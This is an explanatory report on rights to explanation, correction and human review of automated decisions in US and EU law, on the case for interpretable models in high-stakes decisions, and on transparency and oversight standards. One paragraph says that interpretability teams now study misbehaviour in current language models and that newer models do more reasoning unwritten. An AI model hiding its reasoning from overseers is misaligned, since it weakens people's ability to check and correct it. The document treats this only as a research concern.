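| 3 April | She follows a link and finds the names of the tool, its developer and the data broker | Statute, but naming each data source comes from the draft |
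| 18 May | She receives the data used about her, including the eviction judgment | Statute, with the draft's 45-day limit |
| 2 July | The company corrects the record, reconsiders her application and sends her the result | Statute, with the draft's 45-day limit |

The process takes 120 days, but the wording of the first letter could shorten it. If the company gives "an eviction judgment from 2024" as the reason, she knows on 3 April that it has confused her with someone else and can ask for a correction that day. She would then have an answer by 18 May. If the letter only mentions "prior rental history", she may think of a late payment and never ask for the data. The draft gives "prior rental history and credit score" as an example of an acceptable reason, which would not help her much. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the rules, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill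 argues that people must be able to identify the grounds of a decision before they can raise a material objection.

The statute excludes scores, predictions and opinions from correction, so she cannot demand that the company change the score of 41. But she can have the eviction judgment removed, and under the draft the company must then repeat the decision with the correct data, which might raise her score to 72. If the record had been accurate and the tool had given it too much weight, she would have nothing to correct and would have to persuade a human reviewer.

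Even a successful correction may not get her the flat. The August draft required the company to suspend the refusal during correction and review "where possible", but the company may have let the flat to someone else by July. The company also only has to correct its own systems. Unless she disputes the error with the data broker under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the next landlord may receive the same false record.

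### New York City, Illinois and California

Other American laws give affected people different information at different times.

| Law | Before the decision | After an unfavourable decision | Correction or review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal credit law | No notice of automated scoring | Specific principal reasons | Dispute of errors in a credit report |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Notice to candidates and a published bias audit | No explanation required | None required |
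| Illinois employment law | Notice that the employer uses AI | No explanation required | Discrimination complaint |
| California's privacy rules | Detailed notice of how the system works | Explanation on request | Opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | General public notice | Description of the decision and the tool's role | Correction of data, and human review where commercially reasonable |

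New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias each year, and must publish a summary of the results. They must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using a tool. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races, so it can reveal a pattern that a rejected candidate could not see. But the rules cover only tools that an employer relies on alone, weighs more heavily than any other criterion, or uses to overrule other conclusions, so an employer that gives a tool's score and an interview equal weight can fall outside the law.

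Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants and employees when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. The law also bans uses that have a discriminatory effect. It is part of the state's Human Rights Act, so a rejected applicant can file a complaint with a state agency and may eventually sue. Colorado's new law gives applicants no such right if an employer fails to notify them.

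California's rules also take effect on 1 January 2027, for businesses above certain revenue or data thresholds. According to Zweifel-Keegan, they apply only when a system replaces human involvement in a significant decision. A person counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information and have authority to change the decision. A recruiter who confirms 150 labels in ten minutes would not count as involved, so his employer would have to comply. If he read every CV instead, California's rules would not apply, though Colorado's might if the label influenced him.

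Californians can ask a business how an automated system processed their information, what output it gave and how the business used that output. Businesses must also offer either an alternative process without the system or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Hiring tools that only assess whether someone can do the job are exempt from this second requirement if they work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. Many rejected job applicants could therefore receive an explanation but have no right to ask a person to reconsider the decision.

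### How employers complied in New York

New York's law offers the best evidence so far on what happens after a notice duty takes effect. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. They found bias audits from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have decided that the law did not cover the tools they used. Since employers make that judgement privately, a job seeker who finds no notice cannot tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law.

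The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department had received only two complaints about automated hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025. When auditors called the city's information line to ask about such tools, operators misdirected three quarters of the calls.

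Two complaints in two years are poor evidence that employers complied, because candidates who never receive a notice may not know that a tool was involved. They have the strongest grounds for complaint but are the least likely to make one. Colorado's complaint-driven enforcement could have the same weakness. A regulator could address this by requiring employers to register their tools or by inspecting employers that have published nothing.

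### Federal attempts to override state laws

Federal politicians have tried to stop states from making AI laws of this kind. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Supporters then failed to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that criticised Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination and told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

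An executive order cannot repeal a state law; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. The order's criticism was also aimed at the 2024 Colorado Act, and Colorado has since dropped that act's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Laws that only require notices and explanations may be an easier political compromise, even though they leave more of the checking to individuals.

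### Explanations under EU law

Two EU laws give rights to people affected by automated decisions. One of them, the GDPR, entitles people under Article 15 to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions with significant effects. Since the SCHUFA judgment, such decisions can include producing a credit score, if someone else relies heavily on it.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what people must be told about automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.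 It might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

Such an explanation is more useful than just naming the factor, which US credit law allows. An applicant who reads "You would have passed with two more years at your address" knows what to check and what would help next time. If a company claims the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the applicant's interest in an explanation. In Colorado, a deployer may withhold a trade secret and need only tell the consumer that it has done so.

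Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a person takes part, if the deployer based them on the output of a listed high-risk system (critical infrastructure is excluded). It entitles people to learn the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but only where other EU law does not already give them this right. It does not include a right to correction or human review, so people seeking either must use the GDPR or national law.

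### Whether people understand and use explanations

People can find and correct errors in their records, at least with help. In 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission reported on a study in which 1,001 consumers reviewed their credit reports with trained assistants. About 26% found an error that might affect their credit score. After disputes, 21% of all participants had a report changed, 13% had a different score and about 5% moved into a category where they could expect cheaper credit.

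About four in five participants who found a potentially important error got their report changed, so correction rights can work. But these participants volunteered, received their full reports and had someone to guide them. A rejected tenant with a one-page letter would probably find fewer errors. The study also covered only mistakes in the data, which people can recognise from their own lives, not mistakes in how a model used the data.

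Most research on explanations for affected people measures perceived fairness. In *"There Is Not Enough Information"* (2022), Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski showed people explanations of automated loan decisions. The amount of information affected how adequate people found the explanation, which was linked to their trust in the system. The study did not test whether people could spot a wrong decision. An explanation that makes a wrong refusal seem fair may discourage the applicant from contesting it.

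Counting how often people use their rights, and with what results, would provide better evidence. From January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report each year on enforcement actions and cure periods, but the statute does not require figures on how many people asked for data, corrected an error or won a review. Deployers must keep compliance records for at least three years, and the August draft called for a written justification for each review. The attorney general could use such records to compare companies. If a landlord refused 2,000 applicants and only five asked for their data, the notices might be hard to understand or the process too slow to be worthwhile. If 40 of 50 reviews led to a reversal, the landlord should check the tool.

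## Whether high-stakes decisions should require interpretable models

When a landlord's scoring model is simple enough to work through by hand, the landlord can tell a rejected applicant exactly what lowered her score. With a complex model, the landlord needs extra software to estimate the reasons, and the estimate may be wrong. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if an equally accurate interpretable one exists.

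### Rudin's argument

Rudin counts a model as opaque if it is too complicated for people to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. Her argument has four steps:

1. Explanation software usually builds a second, simpler model that approximates the opaque one, so some of its explanations are wrong.
2. On many high-stakes problems, an interpretable model is as accurate as an opaque one.
3. Replacing the opaque model then costs no accuracy, and the new model's explanations are always true of the model.
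4. Organisations should therefore use the interpretable model.

A simpler model used to explain an opaque one will almost inevitably misdescribe it in some cases. If the simpler model matched the opaque one in every case, people could use it instead. If it matches in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the original in the other 10%, and the reader does not know which cases those are.

An explanation that matches a model's predictions can still give the wrong reasons for them. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal record, which are correlated with race in the data Rudin has studied. An explanation model could reproduce their predictions fairly well by using race. Its explanation would then list race as a factor against a defendant, although the original model never used it.

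The claim is weaker for explanations that do not need a second model. If a lender reruns its model with $1,000 less debt and the applicant passes, the statement that she would have passed with $1,000 less debt is exactly true. Rudin replies that such statements do not help people combine a prediction with facts the model lacks, but that does not make them false.

Researchers can measure how much is lost when explanations are used in place of an opaque model. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) describes a test in which researchers compared a model with a predictor built from its explanations. The gap was small on their datasets, but a small average gap can hide seriously wrong explanations in individual cases. Explanation software can also introduce its own bugs. During development, the researchers found that their code was reading the output of LIME, a popular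 explanation method, backwards.

### A rule list and a points score

Rudin's best-known example predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. An algorithm called CORELS learned these rules from records in Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
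- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A 22-year-old man with two prior offences is too old for the first rule but meets the second, so the list predicts arrest. At 24, with the same record, he would meet none of the rules and the list would predict no arrest. The list also predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 19-year-old woman with no record. A court can see from the rules that sex affects the prediction and decide whether it should.

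A points score works in a similar way. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (Chi and Birbil, 2026) uses data on 150,000 borrowers to build a score for the risk that someone will fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within two years. The last column applies the score to an invented borrower.

| Feature | Points | Borrower |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 52 or over | −2 | Aged 45: 0 |
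| Share of revolving credit in use, to the nearest tenth | 10 × share | 62%: 6 |
| Eight or more open loans and credit lines | +1 | Nine: 1 |
| At least one real estate loan | −1 | A mortgage: −1 |
| Any past delinquency | +9 | One payment 40 days late: 9 |
| Total | | 15 |

A total of 9 or less means a risk of 2.8%, 10 to 14 means 14.0%, and 15 to 17 means 26.8%. A lender that accepts risks of up to 10% would therefore flag this borrower for further review. If the late payment belongs to someone else with her name, she can work out for herself that correcting the record lowers her total to 6 and her risk to 2.8%.

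The table also shows that the score adds nine points for any past payment at least 30 days late, so one payment 40 days late counts as much as a long history of unpaid debts. This choice is questionable, and a regulator could ask the lender to justify it without seeing any of the lender's data.

### Why many models are almost equally accurate

It may seem surprising that four lines of rules could compete with a complicated model. The usual explanation is the "Rashomon effect", a term the statistician Leo Breiman used for cases in which many different models describe the same data about equally well. *Can we Agree?* (2023) defines the set of near-equal models as

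R = { *f* in *F* : L(*f*) ≤ L(*f*\*) + ε }

*F* is the class of models under consideration, L(*f*) is the error of model *f* on the training data, *f*\* is the best model, and ε is the extra error people will tolerate.

The set of about equally good models tends to be large when outcomes are noisy. Whether a borrower defaults may depend on an illness or a redundancy next year, which no application form records. A very flexible model will fit chance patterns in the old data and do worse on new borrowers. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that noise therefore leads developers to use simpler models, and leaves a larger share of those models about equally good.

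*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives a formal version of the argument. If the set of good models is large enough, and simple models can closely approximate complicated ones, then the set must contain a simple model. Either condition can fail, so the result indicates where to look for an interpretable model but doesn't guarantee that every problem has one. Finding one can also take a lot of computation.

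Near-equal accuracy also creates a problem, because models that are about equally accurate can still make different decisions about the same people. Two models that each judge 80% of applicants correctly could disagree about as many as 40% of them, if they never make the same mistake. The lender's choice of model then determines the outcome for many applicants, even though neither model is more accurate. *Can we Agree?* points out that the models may also rely on different features. One model might refuse an applicant because of her address while another that is just as good accepts her, so the stated reason reflects the model more than the applicant. Rudin's supporters see this as an opportunity, because a lender can choose the model that is easier to follow or fairer without losing accuracy.

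### Accuracy on tabular data

The reoffending case supports Rudin. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It needs more than 130 factors, yet in Broward County its error rates are similar to those of the short rule list. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) found that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time there, and a simple formula using only age and prior convictions about 67%. Both are wrong about one person in three, so matching COMPAS's accuracy is a low standard.

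Comparisons on other tasks mostly use the AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who goes on to default, for example, than to one who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The opaque models in these comparisons are usually ones that combine many decision trees, such as XGBoost and LightGBM. One of the strongest interpretable methods is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature and sometimes for pairs of features. People can inspect the curves as plots, but calculating a prediction by hand would be impractical.

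In *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) trained models on older loans from the Lending Club platform and tested them on newer ones. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares methods on 40 datasets. The table also includes results from two studies already described.

| Source and task | Interpretable model | Opaque model |
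|---|---|---|
| Schwartz and colleagues, loan default | Logistic regression 0.665, EBM 0.674 | XGBoost 0.669 |
| *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, average of 40 datasets | EBM 0.919 | LightGBM 0.917 |
| Chi and Birbil, income above $50,000 | Points score 0.880 | XGBoost 0.894 |
| *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* | Sum of curves 0.900 | 0.917 |

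The EBM's lead in the 40-dataset comparison comes from 16 synthetic datasets. On the 24 real ones, the published averages imply that the EBM and LightGBM are practically tied, with AUCs of about 0.908 and 0.909. More compact models trailed by 0.006 to 0.014 overall. The interpretable models that match opaque ones are therefore often harder to read than a short rule list, and an employer that wants a model its recruiters can memorise may have to give up some accuracy.

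Results for credit vary. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark of 41 methods in which combinations of models gained 3 to 5 points. Regulated lenders still mostly use logistic regression, so they may be giving up some accuracy. Schwartz and colleagues found almost no gap, but they did not tune their models extensively, and better tuning might have helped XGBoost more. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition for opaque models with explanations. According to Rudin, interpretable models did just as well, and one won a prize.

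*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports 0.843 for an EBM and 0.844 for the best alternative in heart disease screening. As the title indicates, the paper attributes differences in reported accuracy to input variables that reveal the outcome, rather than to model type.

Simple models can also fail badly. *XNNTab* (2025) reports F1 scores on seven tabular datasets. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Logistic regression scored 0.224 on one dataset and 0.358 on another, while XGBoost scored 0.638 and 0.974. A neural network designed to be interpretable scored 0.634 and 0.955 on the same two, so a poor result from one interpretable method does not show that all of them will fail.

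Rudin adds that interpretable models can help developers correct their data, a benefit that comparisons on a fixed dataset miss. When she worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City, algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data, but understanding the results helped the team correct the data, which improved accuracy more. This is a good reason to build an interpretable model during development, but a weaker reason to use one afterwards, because an opaque model would also benefit from the corrected data.

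### Images and language

A sparse points score makes little sense for images, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. Rudin instead describes a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with typical examples it has learned, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. Such networks were about as accurate as the opaque ones they were based on. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites them as evidence that interpretable models can be nearly as accurate as opaque ones for images as well. But the network also learns its own measure of similarity, so a person can see which two patches it matched without knowing why it rated them as similar. This makes it less interpretable than a rule list.

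No comparable interpretable substitute exists for large language models. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to understand neural networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has shifted its focus to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because it increasingly needs to investigate misbehaviour in current models. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. According to Lindsey, newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may not be an adequate alternative.

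Rudin's rule would therefore permit language models wherever no interpretable model performs as well. For some tasks, combining a language model with an interpretable model might work as well as using a language model alone. For example, an employer could use a language model to extract licences and years of experience from each CV, then rank applicants with a published points score. Applicants could check the extracted facts and the arithmetic, although the language model might still have missed something in the CV.

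### A ban or a duty to report

Rudin considers two rules. One would ban an opaque model from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The other would let organisations introduce opaque models but require them to report how accurate interpretable methods are.

A ban on opaque models where an interpretable one performs equally well depends on what counts as equal. Suppose an opaque model is right in 1,620 of 2,000 test cases and an interpretable one in 1,610. They disagree on 100 cases, and the opaque model is right in 55 of these. If the two were equally accurate, the opaque model would still be right in at least 55 of 100 disagreements nearly one time in five, so its lead could be due to chance. But if the gap is real, the opaque model would prevent 500 mistakes in every 100,000 decisions. A regulator would have to decide how large a gap to tolerate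 and require a test large enough to tell whether the actual gap exceeds it.

A company also cannot prove that no interpretable alternative exists, only that it has looked for one. It may have little reason to look hard, because a three-line rule list that anyone can copy is difficult to sell. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public. She accepts that a ban applied too broadly could discourage useful products.

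The reporting duty avoids having to set a tolerance, since a court or hospital could see the gap and decide whether to accept it. But a company could report the result of a half-hearted attempt to build an interpretable model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking among the classification methods, so trying a single method proves little. Regulators could require results from several methods and let an independent analyst repeat the work on the same data. With those additions, the reporting duty is easier to defend on present evidence than the ban, because the size of the gap varies so much from one dataset to the next.

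### The case for validation instead

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that accuracy matters more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Evidence that the drugs work justifies prescribing them. Plausible medical theories have also often turned out to be wrong, so a model is not safer just because its reasons make sense to a doctor.

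Two 2021 papers share Rudin's distrust of after-the-fact explanations but draw a different conclusion. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue that regulators should focus on how well a system performs in the hands of its intended users. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam call for rigorous validation, including on data from outside the place where developers built the model.

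Much of this is compatible with Rudin's position. If an opaque model finds 90 of 100 cancers and the best interpretable one finds 84, her rule allows the opaque model. The remaining disagreement is about whether good test results are enough to justify using an opaque model when an interpretable one is equally accurate.

The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk shows a weakness of relying on validation. A test on past records would have confirmed its prediction, because intensive care had kept those patients alive. Someone reading the model could spot the problem in minutes. A clinical trial might also reveal it, but only after putting patients at risk. The comparison with drugs is also limited, because a model's accuracy can change with a hospital's equipment, while aspirin is the same molecule everywhere. Rudin cites a network that had learned to use the word "portable"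 on X-rays, which indicated the type of machine rather than the patient's condition.

Advocates of validation can answer that an interpretable model needs testing too, since a points score may look sensible and still be inaccurate. But the 2026 review of outcome tests for AI medical devices found that the evidence these advocates ask for is rare.

### Overseers, auditors and affected people

Rudin expects interpretable models to help the people who use them. COMPAS does not factor in the seriousness of the current charge, so the judge has to weigh it separately. A judge who can read the model will see this omission, but one who sees only a score may assume the charge is already included. Short models also leave less room for typing errors. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, independently, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with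 three entries. Many mistakes on the longer form would barely change the score, however.

Experiments give less reason to expect that interpretable models will help overseers catch more errors. In the study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see a simple pricing formula corrected its worst mistake less than people who could not. The study did not test whether people notice when a model leaves out a relevant factor, which is the benefit the COMPAS example suggests.

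The benefit to auditors and developers is clearer, because they have time to study the whole model. Schwartz and colleagues noticed that one pairwise effect in their EBM associated smaller loans and higher incomes with more defaults. The model's separate curves for income and loan size were sensible, and adding up to nine pairwise effects improved its F1 score by at most 0.4%, so a lender could leave them out. The researchers also cut the model from more than 80 features to 10 with little loss of accuracy. Even an interpretable model must be read carefully, though, because an EBM adds each pairwise effect to the separate curves, and an odd-looking pairwise effect does not necessarily make the total prediction odd.

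The people affected by a decision may gain the most from interpretable models. A borrower with a score of 15 points can find, without special training, that a wrongly recorded late payment accounts for nine of them, and she has a strong reason to check.

### How close the law comes

No major AI law appears to require interpretable models. Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make a system's output interpretable to deployers, but does not restrict the form of the model. The FDA's independent-review test favors software that shows the basis for its recommendations, but an opaque product can still reach the market as a regulated device. Since 2019, Idaho has required developers of pretrial risk assessment tools to open the underlying data and documents to public inspection, without claiming trade secrecy, but it does not require the models to be simple.

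In 2018, Rudin complained that the GDPR was unclear about whether an explanation had to be faithful to the model. The *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment has since required companies to explain the procedure and principles they actually used. A company that can only approximate how its model reached a decision may struggle to comply, which gives it a reason to choose an interpretable model.

Credit rules come closest to requiring interpretable models. US lenders must give the specific reasons for their decisions, which is easy with a points score, but they may use a complex model if they can still state its reasons accurately. European banking supervisors address complexity directly. According to Schwartz and colleagues, the European Banking Authority advised banks in 2023 to avoid overly complex models when simpler ones give similar results, a softer version of Rudin's ban. In July 2025,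 the European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, clarified how they may use machine learning in their internal models (ECB, 2025). A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes revised guide to internal models* (2025) describes the aim as making such models adequately explainable. A later update kept the criteria on explainability and justified complexity, according to Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)*.

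These expectations are supervisory guidance for the models banks use to calculate how much capital to hold against losses. They do not cover a model used to decide whether an individual gets a loan, unless the bank uses the same model for both.

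## Technical standards for transparency, explainability and human oversight

A bank may have to make its models adequately explainable, and a provider may have to ensure that people can oversee its system "effectively", but neither requirement specifies what to build or what an auditor should check. Technical standards are meant to supply that detail. They are voluntary documents in which committees of experts define terms and set requirements. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the AI Act leaves providers to determine through risk management what level of oversight is "effective" for their product, guided largely by standards.

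### Turning a legal phrase into an audit

Standards bodies normally use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. An auditor can check a requirement only if it is clear what evidence would show that it has been met. The table shows three invented requirements, each of which could implement the duty in Article 14 to keep overseers aware of automation bias.

| Invented requirement | What the auditor checks | What a pass shows |
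|---|---|---|
| The instructions for use shall explain automation bias | One page of the instructions | Recruiters could have read about the bias |
| Overseers shall pass a quiz on automation bias | The quiz results | Recruiters knew about the bias on the day of the quiz |
| The provider shall test the tool with recruiters, using right and wrong labels, and report how many of each they accept | The test report | How well those recruiters told right labels from wrong ones |

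The first requirement is the easiest to check, but only the third produces evidence about recruiters' decisions. The experts who draft the standard therefore strongly influence whether the awareness duty requires a notice or a test.

Their choice has legal weight if the standard is harmonised. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, write harmonised standards for the AI Act at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. According to the Commission, public authorities must then prove that the system does not comply. Providers may comply in some other way, but they must then show that they meet the requirements. An annex to each standard shows which clauses correspond to which parts of the Act, so following a standard on logging gives no presumption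 of compliance with the human oversight requirements.

Suppose a harmonised standard required only a page on automation bias, and a provider wrote one. If logs then showed recruiters confirming a "low fit" label every four seconds, an authority would have to prove that oversight was ineffective even though the provider had followed the standard. Automation bias is hard to prove, so a weak clause could protect applicants less than no clause. A demanding clause would protect them better, and careful providers would know in advance what kind of test an authority would accept.

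### Lists, methods and principles

Several published documents cover transparency or explanations but are not harmonised standards for the Act. ISO/IEC 12792 (*Information technology*, 2025) is a taxonomy of the information that people might need about an AI system. It has four levels: the system's context, the system itself, its models and its datasets. The system level includes intended purposes, functional limitations, precluded uses, human factors and comparisons with alternative systems.

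The taxonomy's shared vocabulary helps an employer write a contract or compare two recruitment tools. But it treats transparency as people receiving relevant information, which doesn't ensure that they can use it well. For instance, a provider could fill in "functional limitations" with either the vague or the usable wording from the earlier CV-screening example.

ISO/IEC TS 6254, also from 2025, describes the aims that different people have for explanations and the methods that might serve each aim. This approach is sensible, since developers and applicants need different explanations. BSI, the British standards body, presents the document as a practical framework for explaining decisions to the people they affect. However, choosing a recognised method does not ensure better decisions. Heatmaps, a recognised method for images, barely helped the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment to resist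 a biased model.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published four principles of explainable AI in 2021, in a report numbered NIST IR 8312:

- The system provides evidence or reasons for its outputs.
- The intended audience can understand them.
- They correctly reflect how the system reached the output.
- The system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and when it is confident enough in its output.

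Rudin thinks explanations of opaque models often break the third principle. The fourth may do the most to prevent overreliance, because a recruiter cannot follow a wrong label that the tool never shows. In the test of 2,000 applications used earlier to illustrate instructions for use, the tool gave 928 "low fit" labels, and 84 of them were wrong. If it withheld the 120 labels for applicants with long career breaks, recruiters would have to judge 13% of the "low fit" cases unaided, but 36% of the wrong labels would disappear. The principles set no threshold for "confident enough", so an auditor would need further criteria to test a product against them.

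### Transparency levels for recruiters and investigators

IEEE 7001-2021, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is easier to audit because it grades transparency from 0 (none) to 5. It covers software as well as robots and has separate scales for different audiences, including users and accident investigators. The table paraphrases the user scale and applies it to the recruitment tool.

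| Level | What users get | What the recruiter gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A label and no documentation |
| 1 | Information on how the system works and what it does in typical situations | A manual with sample CVs and their labels |
| 2 | The same information in interactive form, so that users can rehearse | A practice mode with old applications |
| 3 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system has just done | A button that shows that a career break took 14 points off the score |
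| 4 | An explanation, on request, of what the system would do in a given situation | A way to remove the career break and see whether the label changes |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user | Comments on every CV, with more detail for new recruiters |

For accident investigators, the scale mainly concerns the records a system keeps. Suppose investigators from an equality body want to know why the tool labelled an applicant "low fit". With only a basic record, they can confirm that she got the label. If the tool also logged its inputs and outputs, they can see which version of her CV it used. If it recorded its reasons, they can see that she lost 14 points for a career break, and with tools for analysing the records they can check whether everyone with a career break lost as many.

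The same product can rate well for one audience and badly for another. A tool that generates an explanation when the recruiter presses a button, then discards it, reaches level 3 for the recruiter but leaves investigators little to examine. A tool that stores every component of the score but shows only the label gives investigators more to examine but explains little to the recruiter.

The levels grade the information offered, not how people use it, so a higher level does not imply better reliance. The practice mode at level 2, if it includes wrong labels, might reduce overreliance more than the button at level 3. Seeing an aid miss faults in training helped Bahner's students catch its next miss. Explanations like those at levels 3 and 5, however, have often made people agree more with both right and wrong advice. Level 4 could help a recruiter who already suspects that the career break caused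 the label, but only if he thinks to try it.

The benefit of more detail is clearer for investigators than for recruiters, because investigators already know that something may have gone wrong and can spend days on one case. A regulator could therefore reasonably require a high level of transparency for investigators, but ask for evidence of better decisions, rather than a set level of transparency, for recruiters.

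### What CEN and CENELEC have published

The Commission has requested standards in ten areas, including transparency and human oversight. According to the European Parliament, only EN 18286, on quality management, had been published by 21 October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July, while the Parliament dates it to October. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) gives 12 July for its adoption and 14 October for its entry into force, which may explain the difference.

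EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, so it does not specify what a recruiter should see or how to test the recruiter. A published standard creates a presumption of compliance only after the Commission has assessed it against the Act and cited it.

Buyers can easily mistake other standards for ones that create a presumption of compliance with the Act. CEN and CENELEC adopted ISO/IEC 12792 unchanged as a European standard in November 2025, but that did not make it a harmonised one. The better-known ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, has aims and definitions that do not match the Act's, so the Commission requested a separate standard on quality management. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives a vendor no presumption of compliance.

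The draft standards on transparency and human oversight belong to the prEN 18229 series, where "pr" marks a draft. Their numbering has changed. AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025) refers to a single draft, prEN 18229-1, covering logging, transparency and human oversight. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed separate drafts for logging (Part 1), transparency (Part 2) and human oversight (Part 3).

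Part 2 would support Article 13. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as providing terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market in any sector. VDE still called it a draft on 3 November. If Part 2 specifies how to report performance for groups of people, it could settle some of the choices that Article 13 leaves to providers.

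### The draft on human oversight

More is public about Part 3, which DIN, the German standards body, opened for comment from 7 August to 7 October 2026. The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes several headings that match known causes of poor oversight.

| Heading in prEN 18229-3 | A problem it could address |
|---|---|
| Overload and conflict (5.2.5) | A recruiter has two hours for two hundred applications |
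| Limitations on residual risk (5.4.2) | A provider leaves most of the risk for the employer to control |
| Awareness of automation bias (5.5.1) | A recruiter forgets that he may be accepting labels unchecked |
| Testing for automation bias (5.5.2) | Nobody knows how many wrong labels recruiters accept |
| Override (5.7.3) | Accepting a label takes one click and changing it takes a form |
| Manual reviewer independence mechanisms (5.8.3) | A second officer knows that the first has approved a face match |

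Testing has a separate heading, although Article 14 mentions only awareness. In February, VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) did not include automation bias in its list of expected topics, but that list was a short summary of an earlier draft.

Readers cannot tell from a heading whether providers "shall" or "should" test, whom they must test, whether they must plant wrong outputs, or what result would be good enough. The two clauses on automation bias share page 21 with the start of the next topic, while the rules on biometric identification take up about two pages. That leaves enough space for a strict duty to test, but probably not for a method with the rules on sample size and planted errors that human factors testing would need, so providers may have to look elsewhere for a method or devise their own.

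An international document on the same subject, ISO/IEC 42105, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was still under development in July. It is written as guidance, so it is unlikely to establish what an auditor must demand.

### Checklists and experiments

Anyone writing the details of a testing clause must decide how much evidence to require. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes options ranging from checklists to experiments.

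A checklist turns Article 14 into items an auditor can tick, such as whether someone has told the overseer about the tendency to overtrust AI, whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. Checklists are cheap and familiar from other audits, but Langer and colleagues warn that a company could tick every item without effective oversight. The list could also grow indefinitely, as auditors might add the overseer's skills, the length of a shift and much else.

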